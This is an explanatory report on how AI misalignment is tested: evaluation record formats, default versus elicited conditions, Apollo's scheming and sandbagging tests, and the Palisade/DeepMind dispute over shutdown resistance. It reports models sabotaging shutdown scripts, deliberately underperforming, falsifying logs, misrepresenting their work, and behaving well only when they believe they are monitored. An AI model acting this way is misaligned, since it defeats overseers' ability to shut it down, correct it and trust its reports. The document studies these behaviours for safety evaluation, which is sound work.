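Entering "unknown" is not clearly better. As of the July notes in the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, contributors had not settled whether "unknown" should be the fallback for every field. A record that lists its harness version as "unknown" could pass the check on that field unless the website's software treats the word as a blank.

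Allowing blank fields makes sense for a database of old capability scores. It makes less sense for misalignment tests, because stricter rules would exclude far fewer old results and a misalignment rate is very hard to interpret without its settings. A stricter version of the format for these tests could require the effort level, tokens used, scaffold, judge and number of runs, or a reason for each omission. Researchers could then safely combine runs from several groups, which would help them study behaviours too rare for one group to measure.

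### How a misalignment result fits

Most of the audit-log test has a place in the format, and an audit with Petri fits less well.

| Part of the test | Place in the format | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model | Fields for the judge and its prompt | Evaluators must enter these themselves if no converter does |
| Scaffold | Tools, plan, limits and sandbox, among the generation settings | Plan and limits missing from every agent test in the June data |
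| Multi-turn transcript | List of messages and tool calls in the optional file | One list cannot easily show Petri's rollbacks |
| Auditor model | No field of its own | Free text is hard to search or compare |
| Number of samples | A field beside the score | Filled in for 30% of results, averaged over 31 source formats |

Results in the database also show why the record needs to include the scaffold. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% in Claude Code and 42.2% in a scaffold called CORE-Agent. The older Opus 4.1 did better in CORE-Agent (51.1%) than in Claude Code (42.2%).

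The most serious gap is the missing auditor field, because two Petri results with different auditors could look like the same test. Each record describes one model under test, and Batzner and colleagues acknowledge that the format only partly supports tests with several agents. In the July notes, a contributor wrote that support for workflows with several models would have to wait until the format became more modular.

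Conversion can also change a misbehaviour rate. If a sample from lm-eval has no score, the converter enters 0. That 0 counts as a failure on a capability test, but as a clean run on a misalignment test where 1 means misbehaviour. The Inspect converter instead checks whether the answer matches the reference text. In the audit-log test, that text is guidance for the judge, so almost no answer would match it. Evaluators should remove or label unscored runs before converting their logs.

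The coalition does not appear to publish a count of the misalignment tests in its database. None of the 25 most common benchmarks in May was a misalignment test. In November, the Evaluation Cards front page showed six of 93 benchmark families, and the closest to a misalignment test was AgentHarm, which mainly measures misuse. Misalignment results may well be among the thousands that came from papers, but a tester looking for false-report rates to compare with Model A's would probably find few or none. The results that Anthropic released with Bloom, which cover four alignment-related behaviours in 16 models, would be an obvious addition. Each record would need to include Bloom's full configuration in place of the usual link to a dataset.

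## Test the default deployment or the strongest elicitation?

A complete record shows which conditions an evaluator tested, but researchers disagree about which conditions to test. Some want rates for default deployment, the model as ordinary users encounter it. Others favour maximal elicitation, which means searching for the model's worst behaviour. The choice can change the result a lot. For example, adding passages to the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's scheming rate from 3% to 91%.

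### The case for each approach

Let w(s) be the share of real use that happens under conditions s, and p(m, s), as before, model m's chance of misbehaving under them. The rate that people actually meet is

R(m) = Σₛ w(s) · p(m, s)

To estimate R, an evaluator testing the default deployment tries to sample conditions as often as they occur. An evaluator using elicitation chooses conditions where p is high, even if w is tiny. If a model misbehaves 90% of the time under conditions that occur in one conversation in a million, those conditions add less than one case per million conversations to R.

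In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) argue for testing the default deployment. They object that evaluators often draw prompts from "a deliberately distorted slice of possible inputs", and they compared the two approaches. In one, a new model wrote the next reply in a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations. The other used "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For kinds of forbidden content whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the random sample predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time and the challenging prompts 54%, little better than chance.

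That is the best direct evidence for testing the default deployment, but OpenAI's challenging prompts cover only forbidden content, such as harassment, and not deception. The method also did less well at predicting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming the rates would stay the same as the previous model's.

The first argument for elicitation is that the worst behaviour may be too rare to find by sampling. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including one, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 30 million conversations. A product with 100 million conversations a day would produce ten such failures daily.

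Conditions also change as businesses write new system prompts and give models new tools, so w(s) may be zero today and substantial next year. OpenAI gave this reason for its scheming research with Apollo Research, writing in 2025 that deployed models had little opportunity to scheme in seriously harmful ways and that the test environments simulated future situations where they might have more.

A third argument is that a model may behave well only because it recognises a test. Scheming increased when OpenAI and Apollo edited models' reasoning to remove thoughts about being evaluated, and decreased when they inserted such thoughts. Outsiders can't repeat this experiment on closed models without access to the models' raw reasoning.

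Evaluation awareness is a weaker argument for elicitation than it seems, because contrived scenarios are the easiest to recognise as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to label transcripts as tests or real use, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of transcripts from each kind of traditional evaluation, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Adding pressure to a scenario may make it even easier to recognise. An evaluator worried about awareness needs more realistic scenarios, which are closer to what advocates of testing the default deployment want.

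Few of these researchers hold either position without qualification. Williams and colleagues call traditional evaluations crucial for stress tests and rare risks, and OpenAI publishes both kinds of result. In practice, they disagree about which claims each kind of result can support.

### Whose default?

"Default" can mean the API default or the product default. The API default is what a customer gets by naming a model, sending a message and leaving every optional setting unchanged. The product default is what someone gets by opening ChatGPT or Claude Code, where the developer has usually added a long system prompt, tools and further safeguards, and may have chosen a different reasoning effort. The experiments on scaffolds showed that additions like these can change a model's measured safety considerably.

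An outsider can test the API default with a script. Testing the product default is harder, because the evaluator has to run the tests through the product or rebuild it from what the developer has published.

Neither the API default nor a named product's default quite fits the audit-log test, because the company that builds the agent writes its system prompt. Evaluators can only imitate such prompts, and real examples are mostly private. Anyone who claims to have tested "the default" should therefore specify whether they mean the API, a named product or their own idea of a typical business's prompt.

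### Why elicitation works differently for abilities and tendencies

In capability testing, strong elicitation is fairly uncontroversial. An ability can be defined as the best performance under any reasonable conditions:

ability(m) = maxₛ P(success | m, s)

If one prompt in fifty gets a model to solve a problem without giving away the solution, then the model was able to solve it, even though the other 49 prompts failed to show this. In Okumura's business scenarios, the models gave advice without mentioning that correlation is not causation. When a one-sentence follow-up asked them to reconsider the causal relationships, they added this caution in 71% to 100% of cases. The models were therefore able to give the caution from the start, but they still usually left it out when a manager asked for advice.

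The same definition fails for a propensity. Almost any model will lie about the audit log if told to, so the maximum lying rate over all prompts is close to 100% and can't be used to compare models. An evaluator therefore has to exclude some prompts. Direct orders to lie are an obvious exclusion, but a prompt can also supply a motive ("nothing matters except finishing the move") or a method ("nobody reads the log"). If the model then lies, the prompt may have produced the behaviour that the evaluator claims to have found.

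Testers also have no single direction in which to push a system when they measure a propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes a statistical model in which each task has an interval, and a system succeeds if its level of some propensity falls inside that interval. More of an ability is never worse, but a system can have too little caution and break the rule about the log, or too much and refuse to touch the records. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that adding propensities to capabilities improves predictions of how systems perform, which is a reason to measure the two separately.

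In *SchemeArena*, Ruan and colleagues class a scenario as a test of propensity if it gives the agent neither a long-term goal nor hints about how to scheme, and as a test of capability if it gives either. This is stricter than common practice, and their results support it. Across five models, an explicit long-term goal raised scheming more than any other factor they varied.

Agents still schemed at non-trivial rates with every factor switched off. However, Ruan and colleagues had kept a scenario only if at least one model schemed in it when given a goal and a light hint. The 400 scenarios are therefore not a sample of ordinary work, even with the goal removed.

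### Apollo's runs with and without a nudge

Apollo Research ran its scheming tests with and without a "strong goal nudge". With the nudge, the prompt gave the model a goal, such as promoting renewable energy, told it to make sure it achieved the goal in the long term, and added that nothing else mattered. Without the nudge, the prompt gave only the goal. In one test, on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), Apollo also ran a version with no goal.

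With Anthropic's permission, Apollo compared an early version of Claude Opus 4 with the version that Anthropic released. Seven tasks gave these results:

| Version of the prompt | Overall scheming rate, early to released | Tasks with less scheming | Tasks with more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong goal nudge | No significant change | 4 | 3 |
| No nudge, or no goal | Roughly halved | 5 | 1 |

Two groups could have reached different conclusions about Anthropic's later work on the model, each correct for the conditions it tested. A group that tested only with the nudge would have concluded that the work had made no difference to scheming, while a group that left out the nudge would have reported a large improvement.

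Apollo no longer interprets results with the nudge as measuring only whether a model can work out that scheming is useful. It had expected the nudge to override the model's own tendencies, but a model may see that scheming would work and still decline to do it. A score of 70% therefore does not show more ability than a score of 30%. Removing the nudge only partly solves the problem, because most runs without it still assign a goal. Apollo considers only the sandbagging test without a goal to be a clean measure of propensity.

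In that test, the model learns that a high score will have an unwelcome consequence, such as removal of the ability being tested. If it then deliberately scores worse, the motive can't have come from an assigned goal. But the threat still comes from the prompt, so even this test isn't an ordinary deployment.

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports a larger contrast between two of the environments OpenAI used with Apollo. It compares o3 late in its capability training with the o3 that customers received. The misbehaviour rate fell from 95.2% to 0.7% in an environment with a strong nudge, where the model can falsify a log to avoid a penalty, and rose from 1.7% to 10.8% in the sandbagging test without a goal. The environments differ in much more than the nudge, so the nudge may not explain the opposite trends. But anyone who had used the first environment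 as a stand-in for the second would have missed the increase.

OpenAI also doesn't know why the first rate fell. The model may have become more honest, or it may have stopped writing down its reasoning about who was watching. If the model behaves well only because it believes it is monitored, it could stop doing so during deployment whenever it concludes that nobody is checking. A sample of ordinary conversations could easily miss such lapses.

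### The dispute over shutdown resistance

In July 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI agents, published a result that drew wide press coverage. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that their computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs.

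The prompt in those runs did not include an instruction to accept a shutdown. With the words "allow yourself to be shut down" added, three OpenAI models still sabotaged the script in some runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. Grok 3 and the two Claude 4 models never resisted with either prompt.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, offered a less alarming explanation in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. They argued that the user had asked the model to finish the problems and to let itself be shut down, and it could not do both. They built a similar environment, changed the instructions step by step, and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times at each step.

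| What the prompt said | Runs where Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| Allow a shutdown if a warning appears | 84% |
| Allowing a shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Nothing in advance; the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

With the two prompts that gave shutdown priority, o3 and o4-mini also never tried to avoid it in 500 runs. The researchers concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour better than a survival drive, which they did not rule out. They regard the original result as evidence more of accident risk, where a misunderstanding causes harm, than of misalignment.

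Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted any action other than complying as non-compliance, including reading a file or submitting answers early, so Gemini's 7% compliance rate does not mean it sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. Palisade counted only successful sabotage. This difference probably explains much of the gap between Gemini's 84% compliance here and its perfect record in Palisade's test with a similar instruction.

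Palisade had anticipated the objection about ambiguity and tried clearer prompts. One required the model to allow the shutdown even if the task was unfinished, and gave this priority over "literally any other instruction". Resistance became less common, but several OpenAI models continued to disable the script. With a milder prompt that also covered unfinished tasks, codex-mini disabled it in 47% of runs. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's prompts in their own environment, the prompts worked less well than the ones they had written themselves. Prompts that seem equally clear to a person can therefore produce different rates of resistance.

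Palisade also tested for a survival drive by warning models that they would never run again. Resistance to shutdown rose substantially in every model that received the warning. A reader who commented on Palisade's post then rewrote the instructions as a scoring rule, in which the model earned points for allowing a shutdown once it received the notice. Resistance fell to 0 in 100 runs for o3 and o4-mini and 1 in 100 for codex-mini. Adding Palisade's warning raised o4-mini's count only to 2. The reader had tuned the wording on o4-mini and codex-mini, so their results are less convincing than o3's.

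Both sides accept that the models were mostly trying to finish the task. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* describes models that resist being turned off so they can keep pursuing their goals, and that "go hard" at tasks. The two sides disagree about how worrying this is. One commenter on the Google DeepMind post argued that avoiding shutdown because it would interrupt a task is exactly the reasoning that safety researchers have long feared, and that clearer instructions fix only one case of it. The reply was that a model whose priorities can be set in plain language is much safer than one with a fixed goal of its own. Who is right depends on whether instructions will keep working in situations that nobody thought to mention.

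Ambiguity is a good explanation for o3's 79%, since nobody had told the model to accept a shutdown. It is a poorer explanation for codex-mini's 47%, because that model's prompt included instructions for what to do if the task was unfinished. A model that disables the script anyway is acting against the user's stated intention, whatever the cause, so its behavior counts as misaligned under this report's definition. Neither figure estimates how often a coding agent resists shutdown in normal use.

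How hard an evaluator searched for a behaviour also matters, because a rate found on the second attempt means something different from one found on the two-hundredth. Evaluators rarely report how hard they searched. Palisade says it found the behaviour in about the second set-up it tried, so the result took little effort to elicit. It also says that behavioural research mostly produces "existence proofs", which show that a model can behave in some way but not when or why. It plans to vary prompts, environments and model versions systematically. In the simulated trials of its February 2026 robot demonstration, Palisade again found that explicit instructions reduced resistance without eliminating it.

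### Predicting deployment from public conversations

Outsiders who want to measure default behaviour don't have access to what users type, which is the most useful data. In June 2026, OpenAI tested a public substitute, WildChat, in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026). WildChat contains 1 million conversations from people who received free access to older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to have their conversations published.

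OpenAI took about 100,000 of these conversations, removed the last reply and had each of five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, write a new one. GPT-5 then checked the new replies for 19 kinds of bad behaviour, from hateful content to lying about tools. OpenAI compared the rates of these behaviours with its best estimates for the same models in real use, based on roughly 200,000 or more conversations per model. If a behaviour occurs in 0.003% of conversations, a sample of 100,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one case.

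The predictions were wrong by a factor of about 3 on average, and 95% of them were within a factor of 11. If the rate estimated from WildChat is 0.1%, the true rate is probably between 0.009% and 1.1%. That range is wide, but the behaviours differed in frequency by a factor of 10,000, so the estimates can at least separate common failures from rare ones.

WildChat is less useful for ranking models. Within each category, the five models' order on WildChat correlated with their order in real use at 0.57 on average. Williams and colleagues also tested WildChat and found that it identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

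The results were worst for the behaviours closest to the audit-log test. In the six categories most relevant to agents, which include misrepresenting completed work and lying about tools, errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. This figure compares raw ratios, which can become very large when a behaviour is rare. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and few resemble a long command-line task. Lack of access to the raw reasoning raised the average error for misalignment categories only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, although errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

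Sheahan and Carroll then compared 15 models from four developers. For this comparison they switched from the full deployed system, with its safeguards, to ordinary API calls, so the results describe the models' API defaults. Each model answered 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in a published chart of Petri scores, and their ranking on the WildChat prompts was almost identical to their Petri ranking, with a correlation of 0.97.

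This is surprising, because Petri's auditor looks for serious misbehaviour under pressure, while most WildChat users were asking ordinary questions. Default and elicited tests might measure the same underlying quality, which would make the dispute matter less. Sheahan and Carroll suggest more cautiously that Petri's overall scores depend largely on common failures such as poor refusals. Some of the agreement could also arise because newer models scored better on both measures, and two measures that improve over time will rank models similarly even if they have little else in common. The researchers had also identified some of the models on the Petri chart from their release dates.

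### Whether a test of the model can support a claim about deployment

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, make the more general argument that no test of a model by itself can establish how a deployed system behaves. They write deployed behaviour as

B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model, S is everything built around it (prompts, memory, tools and interface), and C is the context, including the users and the people who oversee the system. Two clinics could use the same model, one passing patients' questions straight to it and the other making it ask about medications and allergies first. A test of M alone gives the same result for both clinics, so it cannot show which one gives safer advice.

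The logic is sound, but it leaves open how much S and C matter in practice. If B hardly changed with them, a model-level test would still be a good guide. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore ran a pilot on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout. Each model answered 15 medical, legal and technical questions under four system prompts, which gave 180 transcripts. Two trained coders scored each transcript from 0 to 2 on several qualities, including verification support (whether the answer helps the user check it), without knowing which prompt had produced it. The table gives the averages for the 12 questions that left out information the model needed.

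| Model | Plain prompt | Ask for missing details first | Propose a plan first | Help the user verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Llama scored highest with the plain prompt, and Claude scored highest with the verification prompt. A business that chose Llama for its default score and then added a verification prompt would have done better with Claude. The change in Claude's score was highly statistically significant, but Llama's differences between prompts could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

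The pilot is small, with 12 answers per cell, and GPT-4o is an old model. The last column measures something close to obedience, since its prompt asks for exactly what the coders scored. More importantly, none of the questions gives a model a reason to deceive anyone. Like the larger scaffold experiments, the pilot supports the claim that surroundings affect models differently, but it provides little evidence of how much they affect misalignment.

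Vishwarupe and colleagues respond to the objection that only model-level tests are cheap and uniform enough to compare developers. They argue that researchers too often choose comparability over validity, and propose testing all models in the same fixed set of scaffolds. They also respond to the objection that companies already monitor their deployed products, arguing that figures such as clicks and completed tasks show whether a product serves the company, not the user.

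Their argument counts against careless claims from either side, since neither an elicited rate nor a rate from the bare API establishes how a product behaves.

### What testing defaults costs

A default deployment is easy to name but hard to reproduce, because developers don't publish everything they add to a product and can change it without notice. Williams and colleagues tracked misbehaviour rates in ChatGPT over time. For the typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in service than it changed when the next model replaced it. Only the largest changes tended to come with new models. System prompt updates, other adjustments during deployment and changes in what users asked may explain part of the variation. Two groups could therefore correctly test the same product a month apart and get different rates.

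Even OpenAI had trouble reproducing its own default. Its simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of the error seems to have come from differences between the simulated and real environments, including a different sampling pipeline. Outsiders know much less than OpenAI does about the real environment.

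OpenAI's measure of real use also leaves out API traffic, business accounts, the coding product Codex and conversations with attached files, where much agentic work takes place. Evaluators can limit the effect of drift by testing all the models in the same week and retesting one older model as a reference, but they can't recreate a default that the developer has withdrawn. An elicited test with a fixed prompt and settings is much easier to repeat.

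### Reporting a default, an extreme and the steps between

A reasonable compromise is to publish rates for near-default use, strong elicitation, and several steps in between. The steps have to be the same for every model, and the evaluator should set them before seeing the results. For the audit-log test, each step could add one sentence to the system prompt. The rates below are invented.

| What the prompt adds | Model A | Model B |
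|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the job and the rule about the log | 0.5% | 2% |
| The move must be finished today | 1% | 3% |
| Finishing the move is the only thing that matters | 20% | 6% |
| Nobody ever reads the log | 60% | 10% |

Model A is safer at the first two steps and much worse at the last two. Neither the top row nor the bottom row alone would reveal this. Which model does less harm overall depends on how businesses write their prompts. If a share q of them write prompts like the last one and the rest write prompts like the first, the two models have equal rates when

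0.5(1 − q) + 60q = 2(1 − q) + 10q

which gives q of about 3%. If fewer than 3% of businesses write such prompts, model A produces fewer false reports. An outsider can measure the rates in the table but has no good way to find out q. Developers could estimate it from their own traffic.

Ruan and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. Qwen models schemed in nearly every run after a light hint, while o1 and o4-mini needed detailed hints to reach similarly high rates. A report that gave only the rates with detailed hints would have made these models look alike.

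Most of the runs this approach needs go to testing the default deployment. With the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference, telling a rate of 0.5% from 2% takes about 860 runs per model, while telling 60% from 10% takes about a dozen. This is one reason published misalignment results lean towards elicited conditions, and a tester with a small budget may have to report the default rate only as an upper limit.

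An evaluator who reports the extreme figure also needs to disclose how many prompts they tried and on which models. A search that concentrates on a few models, like the summer 2026 one with Petri, can make the others look safer. A fixed set of steps avoids this problem in comparisons, but it may miss the prompt that a particular model is most vulnerable to. A separate search for each model can find such prompts, but its results are best published as a list of faults rather than a ranking.

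These figures serve different decisions:

| Figure | Decision it helps with | Decision it serves badly |
|---|---|---|
| Rate in the default product | Whether to use the product; how much harm it does now | Whether a rare catastrophe is possible |
| Rate through the API with a typical business prompt | Which model to build an agent on | How a consumer product behaves |
| Rates at the steps between | Which instructions, permissions and incentives to avoid | How often misbehaviour happens overall |
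| Rate under the strongest elicitation | What to fix in training; whether an agent needs monitoring | Which of two products is safer in ordinary use |

Under the International Network's guidance, the choice of settings depends on the purpose of the test, and this table extends that rule to propensities. Settings are hardest to choose for release decisions, because those decisions depend on both ordinary harm and rare disasters.

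Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, even internally, chiefly because the model schemed at high rates with the strong nudge and at non-zero rates on almost every test without one. Apollo later wrote that it remained unsure whether this advice was right or too cautious. It had not known how Anthropic trained the model or what safeguards would surround it, and it found it hard to extrapolate from artificial scenarios to real use. It said a better recommendation would have been to find out where the scheming came from, especially in the runs without a nudge, and to do more safety training before any deployment.
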